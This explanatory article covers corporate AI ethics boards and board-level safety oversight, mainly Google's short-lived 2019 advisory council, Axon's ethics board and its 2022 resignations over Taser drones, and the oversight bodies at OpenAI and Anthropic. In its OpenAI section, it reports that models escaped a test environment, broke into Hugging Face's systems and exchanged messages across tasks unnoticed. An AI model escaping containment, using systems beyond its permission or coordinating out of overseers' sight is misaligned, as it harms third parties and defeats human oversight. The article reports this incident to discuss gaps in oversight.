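# Corporate AI ethics boards: Google's advisory council, Axon's ethics board and proposals for their design

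## What an AI ethics board is and how it differs from a committee of directors

An AI ethics board is a group that a company asks to promote ethical conduct in its work on artificial intelligence. Depending on the company, the members review products before launch, interpret published principles or advise executives on contentious uses such as policing. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Axon, the maker of Taser stun guns and police body cameras, have all set one up. Two of these attempts became well-known failures. Google dissolved its advisory council in 2019, about a week after announcing it, and most members of Axon's ethics board resigned in 2022. Frontier developers, the companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face the question of who besides their own executives should have a say in whether they release a model. The history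 of these boards bears on that question.

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) defines an ethics board as "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior". This definition covers both a working group of engineers and something close to a private court, so it helps to ask where the members work and whether the company has to follow their decisions. The members of an internal board are employees. One example is DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee, which oversees the laboratory's human rights policy and was involved in the release of the protein-structure system AlphaFold. The members of an external board, such as Google's council, come from outside the company.

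An advisory ethics board can only make recommendations. Microsoft's Aether Committee, for instance, advises the company's leadership on AI. A binding board makes decisions that it can enforce against the company, usually through a contract. In 2023, the only binding board Schuett and colleagues knew of was Meta's Oversight Board, which can overturn decisions about what stays up on Facebook and Instagram. They point out that a company that defies a binding decision faces at worst a claim for breach of contract. Internal ethics boards rarely have binding powers, since a company cannot easily make an enforceable contract with a group of its own staff.

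### What the law gives directors

A board of directors differs from an ethics board because its powers come from law. Delaware's law matters most because most large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, incorporate there. Section 141(a) of the Delaware General Corporation Law requires a company's business and affairs to be managed "by or under the direction of a board of directors", unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. Under section 141(c), the directors can by resolution create a committee and give it nearly all their powers, except over changes to the bylaws and a few matters that need a stockholder vote. Every committee member must be a director, so an outside ethicist cannot join without first joining the board of directors. An external ethics board has only the authority that a contract grants it. Many have only operating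 principles, which are written commitments about information, consultation and independence that the company may or may not honour.

Directors also owe the company duties of care and loyalty, and stockholders can sue on the company's behalf when directors breach them. The duty closest to an ethics board's work is the duty of oversight, which lawyers call Caremark after *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, a 1996 Delaware decision. Caremark, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million after investigations into payments to doctors for referrals. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for reporting such problems to them. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that directors can be liable if they set up no reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously failed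 to monitor it.

Such claims seldom succeed. Allen called the theory "possibly the most difficult" in corporation law for a plaintiff to win on. But in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) the same Supreme Court let a suit go ahead against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak. According to the complaint, the directors had no food safety committee and no regular process for management to report to them on food safety. One can easily imagine a similar claim about model safety at an AI company. But directors owe this duty to the corporation, so harm to the public counts mainly through the harm it does to the company.

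Members of an external ethics board owe only the duties they have agreed to, so no stockholder can bring a *Caremark* claim against them for missing a hazard. Their advice can still have legal consequences once directors receive it. Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on experts chosen with reasonable care, and under the reasoning in *Caremark*, a written warning that directors ignored could be evidence against them.

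Directors also have much stronger rights to information than outside advisers. Section 220(d) gives each director a right to examine the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the job, and if management refuses, the director can go to court. Outside advisers see only what the company shows them, unless their contract provides for more.

As a rule, stockholders can vote a director out but fellow directors cannot. Directors can, however, change a committee's members or abolish it. A company can usually dissolve an external ethics board it appointed whenever it likes, as Google did.

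A board committee can stop a product if the directors have delegated that power to it, and it reports to a board that can dismiss the chief executive. An advisory ethics board can only object, publish its objection if its terms allow, or resign.

### Why a company might still want outsiders

A committee of directors has more legal power than an ethics board in every respect, so the case for outsiders has to rest on other advantages, one of which is expertise. Many directors work part-time and depend on management for information, and Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could act as an independent ally to them. It could also bring in knowledge of ethics, law or affected communities that few directors have. An external ethics board that served several companies might build up even more expertise.

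Outsiders also have less stake in the company's profits. An employee who argues for delaying a lucrative product has to consider their career, and a director has to consider stockholders. Their independence from these pressures is one reason the public might trust outsiders' approval more than the company's own. Outside advisers can also negotiate a right to publish, whereas directors owe the company confidentiality as part of their duty of loyalty. But outsiders know less about how the company works and take longer to learn it, which Schuett and colleagues count among the disadvantages of external ethics boards.

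Critics suspect that many companies want the trust that ethical oversight brings, but not the limits. Using the appearance of oversight for public relations while accepting none of its limits is called ethics washing. An advisory ethics board is well suited to this because the company picks the members, perhaps including a few famous ones, announces them, and remains free to ignore their recommendations.

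Defenders can answer that advisers can still bring informal pressure on a company. Schuett and colleagues list public criticism, resignations, departures by employees and pressure from shareholders, and they think the threat from employees could be serious at a company short of talent. These pressures work only if the advisers learn of the company's plans in time. A member can also resign only once, and doing so leaves the company with one fewer internal critic. A fair test for ethics washing is therefore whether the company has given up some control, for example by promising to inform the board before decisions, allowing it to publish, or making another commitment that would be hard to break.

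### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI assigned its main safety check to a committee of directors. In September 2024 it made its Safety and Security Committee an independent board committee with authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

The company then restructured in October 2025. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, now controls OpenAI Group PBC, the business that builds the models. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company that commits itself to a public purpose as well as to its stockholders. The Foundation appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

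The committee belongs to the Foundation, and its power over OpenAI Group rests on terms in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed so that the state would not object to the restructuring. A contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group is to give the committee "an effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair can observe all meetings of OpenAI Group's directors and receives the information they regularly receive. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation would ordinarily have to balance its mission against stockholders'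 financial interests.

The committee is therefore a board committee of the Foundation in the full legal sense, but for OpenAI Group it is an outside body with a binding contract, like the strongest kind of external ethics board. Unlike such a board, it has a parent, the Foundation, that can dismiss OpenAI Group's directors if the company breaks the contract.

Kolter testified in May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed, that it had caused other delays by asking for more data, and that nobody had pushed back. A September 2026 review by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that monitors the restructuring, reports this testimony but also gives reasons to doubt the committee's oversight. All of the Foundation's directors except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board, so nearly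 all of them were overseeing themselves. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the campaign found no public evidence that it has any staff of its own.

A right to see what directors see is of limited use when management itself has not understood the problem, and an incident in July 2026 shows why staff might matter. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A team at OpenAI had noticed as early as May that agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages, but had not understood what this meant, and the company took about a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack. According to Not For Private Gain, it is not public whether anyone told the committee about the earlier failures.

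In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, to its board of directors and to the committee. He attends meetings of OpenAI Group's directors only as a non-voting observer, which gives the Foundation a second director without a vote there. The memorandum required this by late October, but it refers to a "current" director, so a new appointee arguably may not count.

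Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that the world should judge AI developers "by externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can verify little about the committee's own part in decisions. When OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28, Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, attributed the decision to concerns among the company's researchers and quoted its head of safety systems. The article does not mention the committee, which may have pressed for the delay, approved it or only heard about it.

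### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic lets a group of outsiders select and remove some of its directors. It describes this group, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, as an independent body of five people with no financial stake in the company. The share of directors the Trust selects grew over time by design and reached a majority in 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, a pharmaceutical executive, joined the board of directors, as Anthropic announced.

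According to Anthropic, the trustees also advise the directors and the company's leadership on how to increase the benefits of advanced AI and reduce its risks, which is the usual work of an external ethics board. Unlike such a board, the trustees choose most of the company's directors, which makes their advice harder to ignore. Their power over any single product is still indirect. Trustees who objected to a release would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and directors owe their duties to the corporation regardless of who elected them. Under the design that Anthropic published in 2023, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

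The arrangement was still in place in October 2026. The Harvard Crimson, in *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026), reported that the physicist Christopher Stubbs had become a trustee and described the Trust as able to appoint a majority of directors. It also reported that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a trustee since January, had left in August to become Anthropic's first global affairs officer. Holding no shares removes one kind of interest in the company, but a trustee could still take a job there.

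### The EU's Code of Practice

European rules allow either approach. The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* applies, according to the European Commission, only to "the small number of providers of the most advanced models". Measure 8.1 of the chapter covers oversight of how a company manages systemic risk, roughly the risk of large-scale harm from such models. The company can assign this oversight to a committee of its management body in its supervisory function (for an American company, a committee of directors) "or one or multiple suitable independent bodies (such as councils or boards)".

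So an independent council can take the place of a board committee, at least for this purpose. The chapter's glossary doesn't define "suitable" or "independent body", and under Measure 8.1 the overseer must oversee the company's processes but need not have the power to stop a release. A company could therefore plausibly argue that an advisory council is enough. Measure 8.2 would still require the management body to ensure that the council, like everyone else with an assigned responsibility, has appropriate staff, money, computing power and access to information. Few advisory ethics boards have been promised this. Executives would remain responsible for managing the risks, and the directors of a Delaware company would still owe their Caremark duty, whatever they had assigned to the council.

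## How members are chosen: Google's advisory council of 2019

The EU's code leaves companies to work out what makes an outside council suitable. Google had tried to set one up six years earlier. The attempt failed in nine days, mostly because of objections to the members, and the council never advised on anything.

### What Google announced

Google created the council partly because of earlier employee protests over Project Maven, according to Kowitt (2019), in *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council*. Thousands of employees had protested against the company's work on the project, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone images. Google said it would not renew the contract, and in June 2018 it published its AI Principles, which ruled out developing AI for weapons, among other uses.

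On March 26, 2019, Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, or ATEAC. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, wrote in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) that the council would consider some of the hardest questions that came up under the company's AI Principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning.

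Five of the eight members were academics: Alessandro Acquisti, who studies the economics of privacy at Carnegie Mellon; the mathematician Bubacarr Bah; De Kai, who works on language technology in Hong Kong; Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the University of Bath; and the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi. The other three were William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state; Dyan Gibbens, who ran the drone company Trumbull; and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

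The council's members were to serve through 2019 and meet four times, starting in April, and Google planned to publish a report summarising their discussions. They might have had some say over the topics, since Walker told a conference that Google wanted to hear "what agenda they want to set" (Reuters, *Google launches global council to advise on AI and tech ethics*, 2019).

The announcement left out most of the terms that would determine whether the council's advice had any effect. It mentioned no power to stop or delay a product, no right to see internal documents or unreleased systems, and no duty on Google to answer a recommendation. Google may have agreed on some of these terms privately with the members, but outsiders could not tell. BCG Henderson Institute, a consultancy's think tank, later noted that it was unclear which projects the council would monitor or which executives would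 act on its advice.

*What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* (Bryson, 2019) gives the best evidence of what the members would have done. Google wanted them to spend a whole day of the first meeting "stress testing" a proposed policy on face recognition, which was at least a quarter of the time it expected from them for the year. Bryson objects to calling ATEAC an ethics board, because Google wanted members with varied expertise and did not need all of them to know ethics. But ATEAC meets the definition that Schuett and colleagues use, because Google asked it for advice on applying a set of ethical principles.

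### The nine days

On March 30, Acquisti wrote on Twitter that he would not take up his seat because he didn't believe the council was "the right forum" for him to work on fairness and rights. He declined to explain further.

On Monday, April 1, a group of employees published an open letter asking Google to remove James. The Heritage Foundation, which she led, opposed regulating carbon emissions, took a hard line on immigration and had argued against legal protections for LGBTQ people. The employees also cited James's own tweets, including one against the Equality Act, a bill to ban discrimination based on sex, sexual orientation and gender identity. They accused Google of putting "proximity to power" ahead of the welfare of immigrants and of transgender and other LGBTQ people.

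They also argued that the harms of AI fall unevenly and follow older patterns of discrimination, so people from vulnerable communities should be at the centre of decisions about it. MIT Technology Review pointed out in *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019) that some AI systems had already been shown to misidentify transgender people.

By late that afternoon, 855 employees had signed. The count passed 1,600 on Tuesday and reached nearly 2,500 by the end of the week, along with more than 300 supporters from outside the company. Google did not respond that week to requests for comment from Fortune or The Verge.

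Gibbens drew a smaller protest. Google (2019) had described her as a former manager of engineering and logistics for the Global Hawk, a military drone, and her company worked on automation for the energy and defence industries. Employees who had fought Project Maven saw this as a step back. According to *Google’s brand-new AI ethics board is already falling apart* (Piper, 2019), by April 3 there were petitions to remove both women.

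The remaining members now had to defend staying. Asked about serving alongside James, Bryson replied that she knew "worse about one of the other people". Floridi wrote on Facebook that he had personally recommended that Google remove James, but he stayed on the council.

On Thursday, April 4, a Google spokesperson told the news site Vox that the company was dissolving the council, and Google added a note to Walker's original post. The council never met (VentureBeat, *Google's ethics council barely lasted a week*, 2019; The Star, *The Google AI ethics board with actual power is still around*, 2019). Bryson wrote afterwards that the first meeting had still been a few weeks away.

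### Why it failed

Floridi blamed the selection of members. Asking for James's advice was "a grave error", he wrote, and Google had "misjudged what it means to have representative views". He also said he had not known in advance who the other members would be, according to The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council* (2019).

Several of the fourteen experts in MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* made similar complaints. Ellen Pao, the founder of Project Include, called it "a huge mistake" not to tell members about one another. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at Cal Poly, thought the list looked like "some important people we know" and noted that it included only one philosopher. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, pointed out that Google had never explained its criteria.

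Google told Bryson that it had looked for people from a wide range of backgrounds who knew things its own staff did not, and who would speak bluntly but could also listen and change their minds. Bryson concluded that Google had put together "exactly the advisory council they wanted".

James's appointment looks deliberate too. The staff letter reports that the person who took credit for it defended it as a way to get "diversity of thought". MIT Technology Review suggested that Google might have chosen James and Gibbens to appease its critics on the right, since its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met President Trump at about the same time. The timing is only circumstantial evidence, but The Verge's *Inside the Google employee backlash against the Heritage Foundation* (2019) reports that some employees read the appointment the same way and defended it as shrewd politics.

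If Google chose James deliberately, it was careless mainly in not preparing for the reaction. The employees most likely to object had forced Google out of a military contract the year before. Published criteria might not have won them over, since many doubted that James would give transgender people a fair hearing, but Google would have had a public reason for its choice. Bryson had expected the company either to stand by a difficult decision or to fix it, and was surprised that it had no process for doing either.

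Others thought the choice of members hardly mattered, because the council had no power. Vox's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019) called a seat on it "an unpaid, toothless position" and argued that nobody could understand everything Google was doing with AI in four meetings, let alone give nuanced guidance. Raicu also doubted that four meetings a year could redirect products that engineers revise continuously. Sam Gregory of Witness, a human rights organisation, said such a group needs "authority to say no to projects".

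The announcement supports these critics' factual claims, and Bryson doesn't dispute them. Bryson thinks the council was meant to bring in people who thought differently from Google's employees, not to control the company, and that their criticism could have improved the face recognition policy without a veto. This seems right for a company that is still unsure about a draft, which may well listen to a good objection. But a company is much less likely to listen when acting on the objection would cost it a large contract, and the members would have had no way to make Google listen.

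ATEAC's lack of power may have contributed to its rapid collapse but doesn't explain it, since a weak council can carry on unnoticed for years. With no terms of reference to examine and no record of past advice, people could judge the council only by its list of members. The complaint about power is also in tension with the complaint about James. If the council could not influence Google, a seat on it gave James status but little say over products. The letter objected to both, arguing that the appointment endorsed James's views and treated them as worthy of "inclusion in its decision making".

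James blamed the employees. In *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible* (2019), a Washington Post article, she wrote that Google had "given in to the mentality of a rage mob". She had joined partly to test her thinking against people who disagreed with her, and the other members had lost the chance to question her. She found it odd that people called her a bigot when, as a black twelve-year-old, she had helped to integrate a white school in Richmond, where other pupils stuck her with pins and pushed her down the stairs.

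Some members who disagreed with James shared part of this view. Bryson said that "bullying and shunning" were not solutions and would have preferred to argue with James in the meetings. Floridi did not think that "resigning before even trying" was the best course. Google's explanation that the council could not work as intended "in the current environment" also points to outside pressure. Common Dreams (2019) reported that the organisers of the letter claimed credit, writing, "ATEAC is over, and we did this together."

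The staff letter had asked Google to remove only James. Google could have done that, or kept James and explained why, but it dismissed all seven members who remained after Acquisti's withdrawal. Staff pressure explains why Google had to respond, but not why it dismissed the whole council. The organisers also denied that they had attacked a fair attempt to include varied opinions. Their letter called the "diversity of thought" defence "a weaponization of the language of diversity" (reproduced in Boing Boing, 2019).

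James's article suggests, perhaps unintentionally, that Google had not made the role clear. She thought Google had invited her to reassure conservatives who suspected it of skewing its search results against them, but people at Google had told Bryson that no member was there to represent any particular group. An organisation that wants varied views has to decide whether to invite people as individuals or as representatives of groups, because an employee may accept an adviser who has offensive opinions and a useful skill, but not one invited to speak for those opinions.

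The letter was probably the immediate cause of the council's collapse. Google had few alternatives to dissolving the council, because it had published no reasons for its choices and no procedure for replacing a member. Later proposals would have a formation committee choose the members.

### What Google did afterwards

Google promised to find "different ways of getting outside opinions" but does not appear to have replaced ATEAC with another external council. Internal reviewers kept the power to decide.

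Google's undated summary, *The AI Principles Review Process*, describes how the company's internal reviews work. Any team can ask for a review. The reviewers weigh the likely benefits and harms of a technology, consult specialists inside the company and apply precedents from earlier cases. They then decide whether Google should pursue the application, but a council of senior executives takes over if the decision could affect several products. Google consults outside advisers, such as human rights experts, only "if necessary", and the summary lists them under the last step, after the decision. It links to one example, a human rights assessment of a Google product by the consultancy BSR.

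Advice on a single product can be more useful than four general meetings a year, because the adviser studies that product in detail. But Google picks both the adviser and the question. Nobody outside the company has a standing seat that would let them raise a problem Google has not asked about, or resign in protest.

Critics who worked for Google were not secure in their jobs either. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, a researcher known for showing that facial recognition works less well on Black people than on white people, said that Google had fired her by email. Google said it had accepted her resignation after a conflict over a paper critical of its technology. Two months later Google put its Ethical AI team and several other fairness teams under a new head, Marian Croak, as Fortune (2021) reported.

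In February 2025 Google rewrote its AI Principles. It dropped its promises not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, according to Fortune (2025). Quartz reported that it instead committed to "appropriate human oversight" and to "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson pointed to a blog post that did not mention the old promises. In a letter to the company, Senator Markey's office criticised the post's vague language. ATEAC's whole task had been to advise on these principles, but even if it had survived, its published terms would not have entitled its members to advance notice of the revision.

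Google still consults outsiders, but insiders make the decisions. Its 2025 report on responsible AI mentions "external domain expertise", and Google (2026) writes that internal and external experts help to develop its policies. According to Google's *2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*, a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, approves the release of models. A separate Futures Council of senior managers and directors of Google's parent company, Alphabet, makes recommendations on long-term opportunities and risks. Because some of its members are not directors, the Futures Council as a whole cannot be a board committee under Delaware law, and it has an advisory role, as ATEAC did.

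## How advice is given and overridden: Axon's ethics board, 2018 to 2022

Axon's ethics board advised the company for four years. It had written rules, its own staff support and regular meetings with the chief executive, whereas Google never told the public how its council would work. Axon followed some of the board's most important recommendations. In June 2022, however, the company announced a weapon after the members had pleaded with it to hold back, and nine of the twelve resigned.

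Axon launched its ethics board on April 26, 2018, to provide expert guidance, "paying particular attention to the impact of AI technology on communities" (Axon, 2018). Axon sells mainly to police departments, and the people officers film or stun have no say in the purchase.

### The civil rights groups' objections

On the same day, more than forty civil rights and civil liberties groups, including the ACLU, the NAACP and the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), wrote to the new ethics board. In the letter, which EFF (2018) posted, they asked the board to declare some products unethical under any conditions. The main one was real-time face recognition on body cameras. The groups argued that it would misidentify innocent people, that some of these errors could be fatal, and that no safeguard could reduce the danger enough.

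They also wanted the ethics board to give a central place to people from heavily policed neighbourhoods, such as survivors of police violence, and warned that the process would otherwise have "no legitimacy". They suggested that Axon use its contracts to forbid unethical uses and take products back from agencies that broke the terms. They wanted reviews to cover all of Axon's digital products, because Evidence.com, its online store of police footage, could supply data for AI systems not yet proposed.

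Axon had invited critics from these movements to join its ethics board, but most declined, some because members had to sign non-disclosure agreements. The board regretted their absence and admitted that it was less diverse than it should be. Google had faced a different difficulty when its staff objected to someone the company had invited.

### How the ethics board worked

*First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) describes the board's working methods in unusual detail. Axon picked the first members, with some consultation among them. Those members then suggested others, whom the existing members ratified. By June 2019 the board had eleven members, including computer scientists, lawyers and people with police backgrounds. This method made it harder for Axon to add members friendly to the company, but some members worried that the group would perpetuate itself.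 They were working on a more orderly way to nominate people.

Each member received $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each full meeting, or at most $15,000 a year with two meetings. Some members declined the meeting fee or gave it to charity. Axon also paid $20,000 towards staffing the board to the Policing Project, a centre at New York University School of Law. Barry Friedman, the centre's director, was a member of the board and later its chair. The centre's staff drafted the agendas and checked some of Axon's briefing materials in advance, so the members did not depend entirely on the company to organise their work.

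Under the operating principles, Axon would give the ethics board a chance to discuss the arguments for and against any new AI application or police technology it was considering that might carry substantial ethical risks. It would also consult the members before launching a product that raised ethical concerns. Other principles covered the details of Axon's algorithms, including their logic, inputs and possible biases in their training data. But Axon did not promise to follow the board's advice, answer it in writing or wait any set time before acting.

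Employees with concerns could go to either of two ombudspeople: an Axon employee outside the AI team's chain of command or a member of the ethics board. Both would raise problems with Axon's leadership. That could help an engineer whose manager ignored the rules, but it would be little help if the chief executive broke them.

Non-disclosure agreements barred members from discussing a technology while Axon was developing it, but they could discuss it freely once Axon made it public. If Axon dropped the technology, they had to stay silent, so outsiders could not tell how many products members had talked the company out of. Members also needed Axon's consent to warn the public about an unannounced product, although the company had agreed every time they asked to share something with reporters.

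At the first meetings, Axon disclosed so much in its presentations that little time was left for discussion, and once the members learned of a product only shortly before they had to discuss it. Axon then began sending briefings in advance, often as short videos, and timed meetings to fit its development schedule. A subcommittee on face recognition held phone calls between meetings. The members wanted to hear about products before design began, when changes would cost Axon least. They reported that Axon had never refused them information.

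This is the members' own account, from a time when they got on well with Axon. But in their resignation statement three years later, when they had good reason to be harsher, they still credited the company with having listened "for a time".

### The decision on face recognition

The ethics board spent more time on face recognition than on any other technology. Its main concern was face matching, which compares a face with a database to identify the person. It supported a different tool that detects faces in footage so that police can blur them, because the tool makes it cheaper to release the footage to the public.

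The members judged a product in four steps. They described a particular use, looked for benefits, looked for costs, and then considered how design could improve the balance. Some ideas failed at the second step because nobody could identify a meaningful benefit. The members applied the method to three fairly sympathetic uses of face matching: identifying a driver who had forgotten a licence, finding missing people whose families had registered them, and spotting people on a short "most wanted" list.

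All three were more difficult than they first seemed. The members came to doubt that asking for the driver's consent was a good safeguard, because few people feel free to refuse a police officer. They saw value in finding violent offenders, but most open warrants in the United States are for minor offences.

The board concluded that face matching was too unreliable for body cameras and worked less well on people of colour, women and young people. It asked Axon to commit not to develop face matching products, and Axon agreed in 2019 to keep the technology off its body cameras. The board didn't go as far as civil rights groups had wanted, since it left open whether it might approve some uses if the technology became much more accurate and worked equally well for everyone. Axon's founder and chief executive later described the decision as "not yet" in *Exploring the future of responsible facial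 recognition on body-worn cameras* (Smith, 2025).

This was the ethics board's main success, but Axon probably gave up little at the time. The company had told the members that nobody there was working on adding face matching to a product, and camera batteries could not power continuous scanning for a whole shift. But Smith wrote that police agencies wanted the technology, so Axon may have lost some sales. The ethics board had influence here without a veto, as Bryson had hoped Google's council would.

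In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the members listed other results: Axon had withdrawn a new tool for collecting data from social media and had promoted laws to control licence plate readers. They wrote that Axon had also sometimes rejected their advice, and that they had stayed on the board.

### The Taser drone

In 2021 Axon told the ethics board about Project ION, a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot, according to the Policing Project (2023). Under the plan, police would use the weapon only where it might spare an officer from firing a gun.

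The members considered the idea for more than a year and worked out safeguards for a trial. The Policing Project's *ION Takeaways* lists some of them: the drone must never fire autonomously, officers must try to de-escalate first, and a police agency must get authorisation from legislators before using it. In May 2022 the members voted 8–4 against even a small pilot. The Record reported that they had concluded police could easily abuse the weapon, and that they worried about its effect on already over-policed communities of colour.

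The board members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also told it what controls a responsible pilot would need, and they began writing a public report. So far the advisory process had worked as it should. Axon had asked early, the members had studied the question, and the company was free to refuse their advice.

Later that month a gunman attacked Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas. The following Tuesday night Friedman called an emergency video meeting of the ethics board, according to *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us* (2022). He later told The Markup, in *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, that he had "begged Rick not to go public" before consulting the members. Friedman could only ask, whereas a company director could have demanded the plans and called for a vote.

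On June 2, 2022, Smith announced that Axon had begun developing Taser drones for schools and other public places. Axon would install them in advance and surround the sites with cameras that streamed live video. According to Fortune (2022), Smith told Reddit users that a drone might carry up to four Taser darts and a loudspeaker, and could ram an attacker if the darts failed. A human operator would make every decision to use force. Axon expected a working proof of concept in 2023 and a full system in 2024.

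Smith argued that at present "the only viable response to a mass shooter is another person with a gun". He compared the drones to fire sprinklers, which can limit a disaster before help arrives. Balsamo (2022), in *Company halts plans for Taser drone*, quotes him as "catastrophically disappointed" by the police in Uvalde, who had waited more than an hour to confront the gunman. He also said the public should discuss the idea of Taser drones. His 2019 book, *The End of Killing*, had already described one stopping a shooting at a daycare centre.

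Friedman agreed that school shootings were a crisis but asked, "What's the emergency?" Axon itself estimated that the drones were years away, so a few weeks of consultation would not have delayed them. He thought Smith's call for public dialogue was "really just jumping over the head of the board".

Smith later called the school drone "an idea, not a product", in a statement that Police Magazine quoted. The complaint about consultation still stood. One operating principle applied only before a product launch, but the first also covered technologies that Axon was merely considering, and by June 2 the company had announced development and given a timetable. The school plan also differed greatly from the one the members had reviewed, and it depended on constant surveillance, which they had warned Axon against for years.

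### What the resignations achieved

Nine members resigned on Monday, June 6. In their statement, they accepted that they were "advisory only" but objected that Axon had ignored its promise to consult them and had rushed ahead while they were urging it to slow down. Many of them also thought Axon was "trading on the tragedy" of the recent mass shootings in Uvalde and Buffalo.

Axon paused the project the same day. Smith said the public discussion had given the company a "deeper appreciation" of the issues, and he regretted that some members had left before Axon had "a chance to address their technical questions". His regret is hard to accept as stated, because he could have heard those questions before he made the announcement.

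The resignations probably helped bring about the pause, since the 8–4 vote and the private pleas had not stopped Smith. But he was also under pressure from EFF, which had urged people to challenge him during his question session on Reddit, and from the ethics board, which had publicly criticised the plan before the nine members resigned. Nobody outside Axon can say how much each of these mattered.

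By leaving together and explaining why, the members had far more influence than Acquisti did when he left Google's council alone. They could also speak in detail because Axon had made the project public. In January 2023, former members and the Policing Project explained in *Axon’s Project ION* (2023) why they had opposed the original pilot. They warned that operators who see people only as figures on a screen may use force more readily. They also noted that Black students are four times as likely as others to attend a heavily surveilled school.

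Axon did not give up the idea of armed drones. It promoted them again at its TASERCON conference in January 2023. In April it described "less-lethal robotic payloads" as an early concept, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian company whose drones can distract people with a noise as loud as a semi-automatic rifle.

A shareholder, the Jubitz Family Foundation, proposed that Axon stop developing Taser drones. The company replied that police could probably have used such a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of fatal police shootings, but it shared no details when The Markup asked about the analysis. Even if the figure is right, it supports the narrow police use that the ethics board had reviewed and does little to show that drones would stop school shootings.

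In September 2023 Axon said that it still had no Taser drone for sale. Its wider drone business has since grown. In November 2026 it agreed to a $1.2 billion deal to become the exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police in the United States and Canada (Roebuck, 2026, *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police in U.S*). Selling drones to police is very different from arming them, so the deal does not show that the pause has ended.

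The members secured the pause by resigning, but they gave up the chance to question engineers, hear about products years before the public did, and influence what Axon did next. They might have lost this access even if they had stayed, because Axon had just shown that it would ignore its promise to consult them when the chief executive felt strongly enough. Staying would also have lent their names to a process they no longer trusted. But their departure made it easier for Axon to replace the board with something it could manage more closely.

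### The council that replaced it

Axon created the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council in September 2022, first in the United States and a few weeks later in Britain. Axon calls the council independent, but its manager, Regina Holloway, is an Axon vice president who previously worked at the Policing Project. The council reviews "a limited number of early stage products per year", according to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*.

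The council's members include community leaders and advocates of restorative justice, and Axon (2022) stressed the "lived experience" of its members in Britain. Its membership may be closer than the old ethics board's to what the civil rights groups asked for in 2018. But those groups also wanted a review of every digital product, and even advisers who know a community well need to see the plans that might harm it.

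In 2023 The Markup could not find the council's operating principles or any of its reports on Axon's website. The old ethics board's reports also seemed to be gone, and the board's web address led to Smith's letter about the drone pause. Axon later published a report on the council's work in 2023. The next year it covered the council in a broader report that also described the work of Axon's own Community Impact Team, which makes it harder to see what the council itself advised.

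The council still existed in October 2026, when Axon (2026) announced a body camera with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models. The announcement describes the council as a key part of responsible innovation at Axon, but does not mention any advice from the council about the camera.

### The Edmonton trial and the case for law

In December 2025 Axon began testing face recognition on body cameras, which it had turned down in 2019. About 50 police officers in Edmonton, Canada, wore cameras that could match faces against two watch lists. One covered 6,341 people whom police had flagged as dangerous or likely to escape, and the other covered 724 people with serious warrants. The officers did not see the matches, which trained staff reviewed later at the station, according to an Associated Press story in Sentinel Colorado.

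Smith called the trial "early-stage field research" and said that face recognition had become much more accurate. He argued that Axon could learn which safeguards it needed only by testing in real conditions. Parts of the trial's design also followed the board's 2019 advice. The cameras searched for matches only after officers started recording, and a human had to check every match.

The old ethics board's main conditions were stricter than this. Its members had called unequal accuracy across groups "a complete non-starter", and Axon acknowledged in 2025 that distance, lighting and angle can still reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. Friedman wanted Axon to publish its evaluations and thought elected legislators should have debated the trial first. In 2019 he could have asked Axon's engineers such questions and expected detailed answers, but now he had to ask through a reporter.

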